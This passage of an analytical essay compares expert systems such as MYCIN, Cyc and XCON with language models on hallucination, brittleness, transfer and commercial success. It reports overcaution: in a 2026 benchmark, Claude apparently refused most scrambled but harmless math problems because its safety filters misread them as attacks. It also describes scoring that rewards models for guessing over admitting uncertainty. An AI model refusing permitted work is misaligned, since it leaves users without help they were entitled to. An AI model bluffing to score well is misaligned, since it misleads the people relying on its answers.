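It might, if what a model learns from one item helps it elsewhere. PUFF's builders had no use for MYCIN's rules about infections. Pretraining text is much less specialised. Muennighoff and colleagues found that mixing computer code into the training text helped as much as doubling the number of tokens, even though they tested the models only on tasks in ordinary language. Expert tasks probably fall in between. A model trained with a rubric on chest pain may learn to ask about symptoms before giving advice,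 which is useful in other fields, or it may learn only that certain words earn points.

The two shortages differ most in whether the system can add to its own supply of knowledge or data. Expert systems couldn't, and Cyc never began to. Language models already can wherever a program can check their work, so for those tasks the cause of the old bottleneck is gone. Models may also do some of the work of producing expert data. TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation* reports Mercor's statement that it spends three times as much on running models as on salaries, though the salary figure presumably excludes contractors. For work that only a person can judge, developers still depend on people's time.

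Foody writes that demand for specialised knowledge "compounds" as models become more capable. Foody's company sells that knowledge, and demand could also rise because better models are worth training for more jobs. Cyc's builders chose a better measure, which was how many new entries each new article required. For language models, the equivalent is the number of expert-written tasks needed to bring a model to a given standard in a profession it hasn't been trained in. If this number falls with each profession added, the models are learning something general from the earlier professions. If it stays level, developers are buying knowledge one field at a time, as the makers of expert systems did.

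## Brittleness in expert systems and hallucination in language models

People who rely on a system need a warning when a case falls outside its knowledge, and expert systems usually gave none. Sceptics say that language models have the same defect and that their errors are more persuasive, because a model that lacks a fact often supplies a false one in fluent prose.

### Telling the failures apart

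A system is brittle if it fails sharply on cases slightly outside those it was prepared for. McCarthy used the word in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984) for programs that were hard to extend beyond their designers' original plans and usually couldn't recognise their own limits. Lenat and Feigenbaum compared an expert system's competence to a high plateau that ends in a cliff. They wrote that human competence has limits too, but its plateau is wider and its slope gentler. An engineer with an unfamiliar faulty circuit can fall back on general electronics, then look for breaks as a plumber looks for leaks, and finally try hitting the device.

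Hallucination is a fluent and confident statement by a language model that is false or unsupported. It differs from several other failures:

- An ordinary error is a slip on a case the system normally gets right, such as one wrong sum in a hundred.
- Ignorance is the lack of an answer, and does little harm if the system reports it.
- Unreliability means that the same input leads to a good result on one run and a bad one on the next. Language models can do this because they usually pick each token partly at random. MYCIN followed fixed rules, so it could be brittle without being unreliable.

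These failures can occur together. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the right date is in autumn. The model was ignorant of the date and hallucinated one each time. It was also unreliable, since its answers differed, and this was useful here because anyone comparing them could tell that they were guesses.

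### MYCIN outside its field

According to McCarthy, MYCIN scored better within its field than practising doctors and about as well as experts on bacterial disease. But if a doctor entered that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but without treatment for the diarrhoea, the patient would probably die long before the two weeks were up.

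MYCIN could store information about bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection and drugs. It had no representation of illness or death, so it couldn't compare how long a drug takes to work with how long a patient has to live.

MYCIN did reject some unfamiliar input. It replied "unrecognized response" to new names, such as that of the bacterium behind Legionnaires' disease, which scientists identified only after the program was finished. When no rule matched, the program could safely stop. The danger arose when a rule matched a situation its writer hadn't had in mind, and the program had no way to detect the difference.

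The best-known examples of brittleness are illustrations, not recorded program runs. Lenat and Feigenbaum wrote only that a program "might" diagnose measles in a rusty car. In a 1980s talk, *Artificial Intelligence as Common Sense Knowledge*, Lenat joked that if MYCIN were asked about a broken bicycle, it would name the kind of meningitis the bicycle most likely had.

A more realistic example in the 1987 paper is a program that schedules machines in a factory. Somebody accidentally drills a hole through the base plate of a milling machine. Most people would realise that the machine can still work on large parts, but that small ones might fall through. A typical scheduling program can't infer this, because it describes each machine at a single level of detail, with no entry for the base plate.

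Lenat's talk also explains why builders had trouble repairing such gaps. One example is the rule that if a doctor asks whether a patient has X, and the patient says yes, then the patient has X. This works for headaches but may fail for a family history of insanity, because the patient may lie. The builders then add the exception "unless X is something the patient could lie about", which has nothing to do with medicine, and they add another after the next failure.

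Lenat proposed to find the exceptions in advance. He described storing the fact that asking a question is a kind of communication, which works only if the listener understands and the speaker wants to tell the truth. By negating such conditions one at a time, his program produced about half a dozen ways the rule could fail, including the lying patient and a doctor who wasn't really a doctor. Cyc was supposed to cure brittleness this way, since one general fact about communication can protect thousands of rules.

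### Why pretraining leads to false statements

Kalai and colleagues, at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, trace hallucination to two causes. One arises in pretraining, from facts that follow no pattern. A model can learn to spell a word that rarely appears in its training data, because spelling partly follows patterns, but learning a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help it work out another person's.

Their argument uses an estimate devised by Alan Turing. Suppose a training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are about people whose birthday appears only once. Anything that appeared once could easily have been missed, so the number of facts seen once is a guide to how many were never seen. By Turing's estimate, the next birthday statement from the same source has a 20% chance of being about someone whose birthday is not in the text. For such a person,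 a model that has had only pretraining (a base model) can do no better than pick one of 365 dates.

For birthdays, the theorem is

error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of statements that appear once, N is the number of statements and 364 is the number of wrong dates for each person. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, a mismatch between a model's probabilities and how often things occur in the text. It is usually small after pretraining. In the example, the bound is 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ, or 18% minus δ. The model would get at least that share of birthdays wrong even if every statement in its training text were true. The guarantee needs a lot of data, though. With only 10,000 statements the third term is 0.90, and the theorem promises nothing.

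Kalai and Santosh Vempala had proved an earlier version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) examined whether that version could be used as an exact formula and found that the coefficients varied widely with the type of model, its capacity and the data. The theorem therefore gives a minimum hallucination rate under idealised conditions, but it can't predict how often a particular chatbot will be wrong.

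Kalai and colleagues say that hallucination is unavoidable only for base models, although the title of the 2023 paper suggests that it is unavoidable in general. A program with a list of stored answers and a calculator would never hallucinate if it replied "I don't know" to everything else. Such a program would be of little use, however, and they cite other work proving that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

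Better methods can remove the cause of some false statements. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. The model receives the word as tokens such as D, EEP, SEE and K, so most of its letters are not separate inputs. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason before answering, spells the word out and correctly counts one.

### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues think developers have made slow progress in reducing hallucination after pretraining partly because of how they score models. Suppose two models can each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly and have a 20% chance of guessing each of the other 30. The first model answers "I don't know" to those 30, while the second guesses and, on average, gets six right and 24 wrong. A ranking by correct answers puts the second model ahead, 76 to 70, despite its 24 false answers.

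Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. The cautious model still scores 70, while the guesser, with 76 right answers and 24 wrong ones, falls to 76 − 24 × 9 = −140.

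The two models in this example have the same knowledge, but one gives false answers to 24% of the questions and the other to none. A hallucination rate therefore depends on how often a model declines to answer, and also on how obscure the questions are. To compare generations of models fairly, researchers have to ask them the same questions and count wrong answers and refusals separately.

On this account, language models also differ from MYCIN because they often carry information about their own uncertainty. Nothing inside MYCIN changed when a case fell outside its field. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions and found that, before reinforcement learning, answers to which the model gave a 70% probability were right about 70% of the time. After reinforcement learning, the probabilities matched its accuracy less closely. Kalai and colleagues also cite evidence that a model's internal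 activity helps predict whether its statements are true. If developers could train models to act on these signals, they would remove the cause of unmarked failures, not just make them rarer.

But a confidence signal that works on ordinary exam questions may not work on strange ones. Some models give a wrong answer when asked which is heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead. The question looks like a familiar riddle about a pound of feathers and a pound of something that sounds heavier, so a model may be confident and wrong.

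### Altered puzzles

The historian Thomas Haigh tried this kind of question on ChatGPT around 2024, for a column in Communications of the ACM. He used the Monty Hall problem, in which a game show contestant picks one of three doors, with a car behind one and goats behind the other two. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to show a goat and lets the contestant switch. Switching wins two times in three, because the first pick is right only one time in three. ChatGPT explained this correctly.

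Haigh then wrote six versions in which switching doesn't help, changing only a word or two each time. ChatGPT recommended switching in all six. In one, the contestant wants a goat. The first door hides a goat two times in three, so the contestant should keep that door, but ChatGPT advised switching to improve the chance of a car. In another, the host opens a door and reveals the car, but ChatGPT still put the chance of finding it behind a different door at two in three.

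As in the cholera case, the system gave an answer that was right for a familiar problem to a different problem that resembled it, with no sign that anything was wrong. Haigh's six puzzles show that such failures existed, but not how common they were, because he chose the puzzles to provoke failures.

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tested the same weakness systematically. They turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school math word problems, into templates with replaceable names and numbers. They used the templates to make 50 new tests of 100 questions each, which they gave to 25 models. Most models did worse on the new versions than on the originals, perhaps because the originals were in their training data. GPT-4o's drop was negligible.

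Mirzadeh and colleagues also emphasized the variation between the 50 tests, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. For one model, Gemma2-9B, the best and worst scores were more than 12 points apart. If a model had an 85% chance of getting any question right, whatever the names and numbers, luck alone would give its scores on 100-question tests a standard deviation of up to 3.6 points. The best and worst of 50 such tests could easily differ by 15 points.

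Their stronger experiment added an irrelevant clause to math word problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average." He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. Two of the models, including OpenAI's o1-mini, subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Scores fell for every model tested, by over 65% for the small model Phi-3-mini and significantly even for o1-preview. Several models did no better when shown eight solved versions of the same question without the extra clause.

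Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected that the models were copying steps from their training data and could not reason logically. This plausibly explains the kiwi mistakes, since nearly every number in a school word problem matters and using all of them usually works. But the claim that language models can never reason logically is hard to maintain now that they can write proofs that earn gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

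### Altered problems in 2026

Later researchers have tried to identify what makes an altered problem harder. The kiwi clause makes the question longer, adds a number and suggests a subtraction. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) separates these effects by using filler sentences that repeat the number but have no bearing on the calculation (for example, Oliver might be wearing a shirt with a 5 on it). If a model answers correctly with the shirt sentence but fails with the kiwi clause, the clause's misleading meaning caused the failure. Harmless padding changed accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points, so extra length alone made little difference.

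Giving a model exact tools doesn't necessarily help. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) used the changed names and numbers from GSM-Symbolic and found that writing code to solve the problems was less robust than reasoning in words. The model could already do arithmetic of this difficulty reliably. When it misread a problem, the interpreter carried out the wrong calculation without error, much as MYCIN did with cholera.

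In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) took much harder problems from a competition for strong American school students and scrambled the text in 13 ways, such as reversing the words or writing the problem back and forth across a grid. The mathematics stayed the same, and each prompt explained how to undo the scrambling.

| Model | Average drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
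| GPT-5.4 | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% |
| Qwen3-30B (open weights) | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52%, mostly refusals |
| Nemotron-7B (open weights) | 53% |

Claude declined to work on most of the symbol-manipulation problems, and Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attack. A refusal is a different fault from a hallucination because the user knows there is no answer, but a test that counts only right answers scores both the same.

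Even the strong models' scores dropped sharply in some cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% on one set of problems when the text ran back and forth along the rows of the grid, but 65% when it ran up and down the columns, though a person with a pencil would find the two about equally easy.

These scores can't be compared with those from 2024 to show a trend, because a model could do well on one test and badly on the other. Golikov's test changes how a problem is written, while the kiwi clause adds an irrelevant detail that the reader has to ignore.

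### Do failures become rarer as a system grows?

Scaling will eventually resolve brittleness if adding more of the resource steadily reduces these failures. If it only widens the range of inputs a system can handle before failing abruptly, users will keep running into failures outside that range.

For expert systems, Lenat and Feigenbaum expected diminishing returns once only rare cases were left. They also reported that joining programs together didn't help. Builders had hoped that hundreds of large expert systems, once connected, would be more capable than the separate programs, but each program relied on simplifications chosen for a single task, and these prevented the programs from working together. Each system still worked only within its own narrow area and failed abruptly outside it. These observations don't include a failure rate per thousand rules.

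These weaknesses have been measured in language models, with mixed results. The best evidence of improvement is the gap between GPT-5.4 and the small open models in the table. But Mirzadeh and colleagues found in 2024 that the irrelevant clause hurt newer models more than older ones. Golikov and colleagues gave models several unrelated problems in one prompt and scored only the last. Every open model they tested, from 7 billion to 120 billion parameters, got worse as the number of preceding problems rose. The leading closed models held up better. Size alone therefore doesn't seem to remove these weaknesses, and something else the leading developers do seems to help a good deal. That could be longer reasoning, better data or more reinforcement learning, but these tests can't separate their effects.

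Adding an "unless" clause to an expert system repairs one rule, while training a language model can correct a whole class of errors. In the letter-counting example, nobody wrote a rule about the word DEEPSEEK when DeepSeek's developers trained a model to reason. A model that has learned to spell out words and count their letters can do so for any word.

Long tasks require greater reliability at each step. Suppose an agent, a model that acts through tools over many steps, has a 99.5% chance of getting each step right, and one mistake ruins the task. It will finish a 200-step task 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step it will finish 82% of the time, and to finish 99% of the time it must make only about one mistake in 20,000 steps. These figures are too low if the agent can notice and repair its mistakes. If the agent with 99.5% accuracy catches and repairs nine mistakes in ten, its success rate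 rises from 37% to 90%. Detecting failures can therefore help as much as cutting their number tenfold, but both MYCIN and a language model that guesses confidently lack this ability.

### The argument from rare cases

Some sceptics, including Anna Rogers and Gary Marcus, doubt that a language model's failure rate on familiar problems means much, because the world keeps producing new problems. In his talk, Lenat said much the same about the language programs of his time. Researchers would study a paragraph, give the program the knowledge it needed to understand it, and think they had solved the problem, only to find that the next page required a whole new set of facts.

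The argument depends on how many kinds of case there are. Suppose a system can handle only the kinds it has already encountered, and the r-th most common kind occurs with frequency proportional to 1/r. The table gives the probability that the next case is of a new kind.

| Cases met so far | If there are a million kinds | If there are a billion kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 47% | 66% |
| 100,000 | 31% | 55% |
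| 1 million | 15% | 44% |
| 10 million | 3% | 33% |
| 100 million | Almost none | 22% |

If there are a million kinds of case, the system stops meeting unfamiliar ones once it has seen enough. With a billion kinds, each tenfold increase in the number of cases it has seen lowers the share of new cases that are unfamiliar by only about 11 percentage points, and more than a fifth are still unfamiliar after 100 million cases.

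Lenat and Feigenbaum cited three separate estimates that put common sense at about a million concepts. Marvin Minsky reached one of them by assuming that people store four lasting memories an hour from birth to adulthood, which comes to 800,000 over 200,000 hours. Cyc contained 30 million assertions and still had gaps, which suggests that these estimates were too low.

Proponents of language models can accept the second column but reject the assumption above it, that a system can handle only cases it has met before. Nearly every sum of two ten-digit numbers is new to the person working it out, but the same method still works. A person's birthday, however, can't be worked out from facts about other people. A rare case is therefore a serious obstacle only to the extent that its answer, like a birthday, can't be worked out from what the system has learned about other cases. Even then, the system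 can do what a person would have to do, which is look up the answer or report that it has none.

This reply is weakest for cases like the contestant who wants a goat. A model that reasoned from the words of the puzzle would find the right pattern, but a more familiar one fits almost as well and leads to the wrong answer. Looking things up doesn't help, and a model has no reason to abstain when it assigns high confidence to the wrong answer. People make such mistakes too, as with the riddle about the pound of feathers, and general intelligence doesn't require avoiding them all. The sceptic has to show that these mistakes are common enough in ordinary work, and hard enough to notice, to keep models from doing most of that work.

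## Transfer: how far one training run serves many tasks

How much ordinary work a language model can do depends partly on transfer, which is improvement on one task that comes from training on another. For example, people who speak Spanish usually find Italian easier to learn. A person who takes courses in Spanish and plumbing can do both, but neither course makes the other easier. Observers can mistake broad training for transfer, because they see only that the person has several skills.

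To measure transfer, researchers have to compare two copies of a system that differ only in whether they trained on the other task:

transfer from A to B = (score on B after training on A) − (score on B without it)

The result can be negative, since new training may damage old skills.

The distinction between transfer and breadth affects how many training tasks general intelligence would require. Suppose developers need 1,000 expert-written tasks to bring a model up to standard in one profession, and there are 500 professions. Without transfer, they need 500,000 tasks. If transfer means each profession needs 1% fewer tasks than the one before, they need about 99,000 in total, with only seven for the last profession. Transfer also matters for jobs that nobody put on the list, where breadth doesn't help.

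Dendral, the Stanford program for working out molecular structures, had very little of either. One of its rules detects ketones, molecules in which a carbon atom with a double bond to oxygen sits between two carbon chains. A mass spectrometer breaks molecules up and weighs the pieces. A ketone tends to break on one side or the other of the carbon–oxygen group, which weighs 28 units, and either break can yield a detected piece that includes the group. The weights of these two pieces add up to 28 more than the weight of the molecule, because the group is counted twice. Pieces weighing 57 and 85 therefore fit a ketone of weight 114, since 57 + 85 = 114 + 28.

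Dendral's rule for ketones is good chemistry, but it doesn't help identify other kinds of compounds. The program's builders had to write separate rules for ethers and amines, and improving the amine rule did not help the program identify ketones.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

In 2020 GPT-3 made people take transfer in language models seriously. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI gave it solved examples of a task in the prompt, typically 10 to 100, followed by a new case, without changing its weights. They also gave it an invented word, explaining that to do a "farduddle" means to jump up and down really fast, and asked for a sentence using it. GPT-3 wrote one about a little sister who got excited during a game of tag and started doing "these crazy farduddles".

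With examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right, 80% of three-digit additions and only about 9% of five-digit ones. Brown and colleagues found only 17 of their 2,000 three-digit additions in the training text, so the model had not just memorised the answers. But it had seen many other sums, so this is transfer only to very similar problems. On word puzzles, it removed stray characters from inside a word 67% of the time but could almost never restore a word spelled backwards.

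Brown and colleagues said they could not tell whether the model learned a task from the prompt or recognised one it had met in training. Translation shows how hard this is to settle. Nobody set out to train Google's PaLM to translate, so its ability looked like transfer from reading in several languages. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (2023), Eleftheria Briakou and colleagues found over 30 million pairs of translated sentences in its training text. When they trained small models without such pairs, translation got substantially worse. The effect shrank as the models grew, so the larger ones got more of the skill from elsewhere.

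### A common factor in test scores

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists summarise as a general factor, g. Language models show the same pattern. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) analysed 591 models on 12 tests and found a strong general factor, which was higher in models with more parameters. Yangjun Ruan and colleagues (2024) found that one component accounted for roughly 80% of the differences between models on standard tests. Ryan Burnell and colleagues (2023) studied 29 models on 27 tasks and thought three factors described the scores better than one: reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling.

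Transfer would produce a common factor, but so would breadth. Imagine that every developer builds 12 separate programs, one for each test, and that a program's score depends on the developer's budget plus luck. If differences in budget cause four times as much variance as luck, any two tests have a correlation of

4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8

and the main component accounts for (1 + 11 × 0.8)/12, or 82%, of the variance. That is about what Ruan and colleagues found, although no program in the example has learned anything from another. Large supermarkets sell more fish and more light bulbs than small ones, and nobody concludes that the fish sell the bulbs.

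Adrian Owen and colleagues (2010) had 11,430 people practise online brain-training tasks for six weeks. The participants got better at the tasks they practised but not at others, even closely related ones. So a population can have a strong general factor, as humans do, even though training on one task barely helps with others.

A common factor rules out the idea that models have unrelated strengths, with one company's model best at law and another's at chemistry. It also makes an average over many tests more meaningful, but it can't show whether another year of mathematics training will help with law.

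### Training on mathematics, testing elsewhere

Measuring transfer requires training a model on one subject and testing it on others. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on mathematics alone. One copy went through reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer. Another was trained to reproduce a larger model's step-by-step solutions to the same problems, using only the solutions that ended in the right answer.

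They then gave the models four tests of mathematics, four of other kinds of reasoning (science, medicine, programming and planning) and four of tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions about a passage.

| Average score | Before | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 51.0 | 45.3 |
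| Little reasoning | 45.7 | 53.2 | 21.1 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores it lists average 51.0.)

Both copies learned mathematics about equally well, but the copy trained by imitation lost more than half its score on the simpler tests, and its accuracy at following instructions fell from 69% to 42%. The training method therefore mattered a great deal. Huan and colleagues found the same pattern in more than 20 reasoning models that other developers had released. Most had improved at mathematics but not elsewhere, and the exceptions tended to be those trained by reinforcement learning.

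The positive transfer is smaller than it looks, though, because a single test accounts for most of it in each group. The paper's transferability index divides the average percentage gain on other tests by the average percentage gain in mathematics. For reinforcement learning, the index is 29 on the four tests that need little reasoning. The score on one of these, CoQA, which asks questions about a passage, rose from 10.0 to 28.2, a gain of 182%, while the other three scores rose by 1%, 9% and 14%. Without CoQA, the index is about 5. On the other reasoning tests, the index drops from about 80 to 15 without a planning test whose score rose from 10.7 to 65.4.

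A model of this size that scores 10% on a reading test can probably understand the text. It has had only pretraining, so it may ramble past the answer or give it in the wrong form, and any training that rewards a clean final answer would fix that. The gains in science (43% to 58%) and programming (30% to 41%) are harder to explain this way, and they are the study's best evidence of transfer.

Huan and colleagues also examined what had changed inside the models. After reinforcement learning, the words whose probability had shifted most were largely connectives such as "But" and "So", while imitation had shifted many words unrelated to the problem. This suggests that the model carries over a way of linking and questioning steps, rather than knowledge of mathematics. Their other explanation, that imitation disturbs the model's internal representations more, fits less well. On the tests that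 need little reasoning, the average disturbance was 36.9 for one method and 38.2 for the other, a difference far too small to explain scores of 53 and 21.

Transfer also seems to depend on what the pretraining data contained. Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, applied reinforcement learning to problems from six areas. Performance in mathematics, programming and science, all common in pretraining text, improved even when the training problems came from other areas. Performance on logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables improved substantially only when the model was trained on them directly.

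This may mean that reinforcement learning mostly brings out skills the model already learned in pretraining. Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) found support for this view when they gave models many attempts at each problem. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better on the first attempt, but the original models solved more of the problems when given enough attempts. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA trained for much longer and on more varied tasks, and reported in *ProRL* (2025) that their model could solve some problems the original could not, however many attempts it was given. If reinforcement learning does mostly bring out existing skills, transfer from mathematics will extend roughly as far as the skills learned in pretraining. All of these experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones.

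### Freelance projects

Laboratory tests resemble one another, so a model may transfer well between them and still be of little use at work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields including architecture, video, product design, game development and data analysis. The average project had taken a person about 29 hours. Each agent got the client's brief and files, and human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on six of the 240 projects (2.5%).

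In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2, at high effort, had reached 41.3%, or about 99 of 240 projects. The same table lists about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Chance might move such a score by about three points either way, far less than the 39-point rise.

No expert system could have scored on this index outside the one field its rules covered, so the breadth is new. It is unclear how much of the rise came from transfer. Mazeika and colleagues kept most of the projects private, so models probably hadn't memorised them. But the kind of work in the index is public, and developers were buying practice environments for office work throughout that year, so models may have trained on similar tasks. Developers could measure transfer by leaving one field, such as architecture, out of a model's later training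 and seeing how much of the improvement on architecture projects remains.

The index also leaves out much remote work, including jobs that involve going back and forth with a client. A model that does 41% of projects acceptably still fails on most of them.

### ARC-AGI

Chollet's ARC, now called ARC-AGI, tests skill at unfamiliar tasks. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. GPT-4o scored about 5%. In December 2024 a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 76%, and 88% with far more computation. OpenAI had trained the model on most of the public practice puzzles.

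The second version of the test came out in March 2025. Ordinary people could still solve its puzzles, but o3 scored about 3%. If o3 had learned a general ability to find unfamiliar rules, its score should have fallen less. By February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 85% on the new version, so within a year a newer model had gained whatever o3 lacked.

Breadth may again be part of the answer. Gemini 3 was given the grids only as digits, and the prompt didn't mention colours, but the organisers noticed that its reasoning used the test's own colours for those digits. Evidently its training contained plenty of ARC material. It still had to find the rules of hidden puzzles by itself, which is real transfer, though between very similar puzzles.

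The third version, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small video games that come without instructions, and scores models by comparing the number of moves they need with the number people need. The leading models initially scored below 1%. Initial scores on these tests go out of date quickly, as the second version shows, but they were low on all three versions, which suggests that models do poorly on a new format until their developers have had time to work on it.

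### The Riemann hypothesis

The hardest case to classify comes from mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that the points where the zeta function equals zero all lie on one straight line, apart from a well-understood set. The positions of these points determine how far the count of primes below a given number can differ from a simple estimate.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude, written as 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. Volunteers certified it as correct the next day in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent checkers had accepted every step.

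Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result truly amazing and compared it to Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, a special-purpose feat of brute force that didn't generalise to much else. He pointed out that the proof had needed months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician, as well as the Lean checker and Mathlib, a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics that people had built up over years, and that medicine and business have no equivalent tools.

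Marcus's comparison with Deep Blue fails as a description of the machine. Deep Blue had custom chess chips and couldn't have played draughts, whereas Claude is a general model that also writes software and answers questions about wills. According to *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026), Alpöge used an unreleased version, so outsiders don't know how much extra mathematics training it received. The comparison is more plausible as a claim about the skill, because a general model can have a special-purpose skill, just as someone can be a chess champion without the chess helping them cook, drive or do accounts.

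In the account that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he planned to combine two ideas from a simplified setting and steered the work to the right place to try it. He says Claude then far outpaced him. One of its suggestions, about how long a certain chain of constructions should be, was so surprising that he expected other mathematicians to fall out of their chairs. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the proof, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding it.

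An earlier attempt gives a rough comparison. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how, in August, a staff member just challenged an unreleased Claude to make a serious attempt at the hypothesis. It failed, but it raised the proven share of zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. In November, Claude succeeded with Alpöge's guidance. The guidance presumably helped, but the model may also have improved, and other mathematicians' results from the intervening months gave Claude and Alpöge more to build on.

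Other famous results needed much less help. The Algorithmic Bridge reports that a public OpenAI model proved the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture, a problem about networks open for some 50 years, in one hour, after a prompt told it to spend at least eight hours. *No. 035* (Torres, 2026), a roundup that cites Quanta, reports that most of the hundreds of results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt each. Anthropic reports that Claude ran largely on its own for eleven days to write a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and that people wrote only the one-line goal. Claude was formalising a theorem mathematicians had already proved, which is easier than finding a new proof. Still, this kind of work clearly does not always require a brilliant collaborator.

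Marcus has a stronger case about Lean. Mathlib can't have contained the proof, which is more than eight times as long as the library. But a model that gets 999,999 lines in a million right would still make 17 mistakes over 17 million lines, and any of them could ruin the argument. Nobody was going to find them by reading, since written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. Work on this scale is possible only with a checker that rejects every bad step, and no such checker exists for contracts.

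Eliezer Yudkowsky seems to have drawn the opposite lesson. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, he expects the methods to generalise, making AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including AI research. Marcus would probably dispute Yudkowsky's alarm more than this prediction, since he also says that verifiable methods have helped most in mathematics. They leave open how much work people can test in this way, and whether skill gained there carries over to work they can't test. If it doesn't, models may solve the toughest mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding, as Williams (2026) imagines in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

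Several observations would help to decide:

| Observation | If the skill is special-purpose, like Deep Blue's | If the skill is general |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts use the same model on equally hard problems | They get few results | They get many |
| The model works in a branch of mathematics that Mathlib barely covers | It makes little progress | It writes the missing foundations and carries on |
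| Developers give one of two identical models extra training in mathematics | It gains in mathematics and perhaps programming | It also gains at contracts, tax returns and planning |
| Over several years, researchers track scores on work that no program can check | They fall ever further behind mathematics | They follow mathematics after a delay |

The single-prompt results already point towards the right-hand column on expertise, at least for problems easier than this one. Scores on the Remote Labor Index jumped in the same thirteen months as the advances in mathematics. A general skill would produce gains in both, but developers were training for both, which could also explain the gains.

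The experiment with two identical models would be the most informative, because only it separates transfer from breadth. Huan and colleagues ran it on a model with 14 billion parameters and found modest gains in science and programming. A leading developer could repeat it at full size and have the models draft real contracts as well, graded by lawyers who don't know which model wrote each draft.

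## Commercial success and success at general intelligence

Outside research, people often judge an AI method by whether it makes money. A system is a commercial success if it keeps earning or saving more than it costs to build and run. Success at general intelligence depends on how much mental work the system can do, regardless of what it earns. A company can profit from a program that does only one job if that job is expensive enough. A generally intelligent program could lose money if it cost $1,000 an hour to run and a person would do the same work for $50, or if its developer thought it too dangerous to sell.

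| | Generally intelligent | Not generally intelligent |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial success | None so far | XCON; Cyc, on a small scale; language models in 2026, with reservations |
| No commercial success | None so far | Deep Blue; Watson |

No system yet counts as generally intelligent, so nobody knows what such a system's earnings would look like, or whether they would differ from those of a very useful narrow one. Language models don't qualify for now because even the best public ones fail most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Proponents of scaling expect them to become generally intelligent.

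### XCON

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) let customers assemble a computer from many different parts. Polit, who worked at DEC, recalls in *R1 And Beyond* that some orders combined parts that didn't work together, while others lacked something essential. Technical editors had to check the orders, which caused a bottleneck, and many attempts to automate the job had failed. XCON, an expert system from Carnegie Mellon University, took over the checking and worked out where each part should go in the cabinet. One of its rules might be to add a controller if an order includes a disk drive and no existing controller has a free socket for it.

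DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year, according to Communications of the ACM. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* gives $25 million for XCON. DEC had some reason to report a high figure, since it sold computers to AI researchers and XCON had made it look like a leader in the field. But it kept using and extending the program for years, which it wouldn't have done if the program had little practical use.

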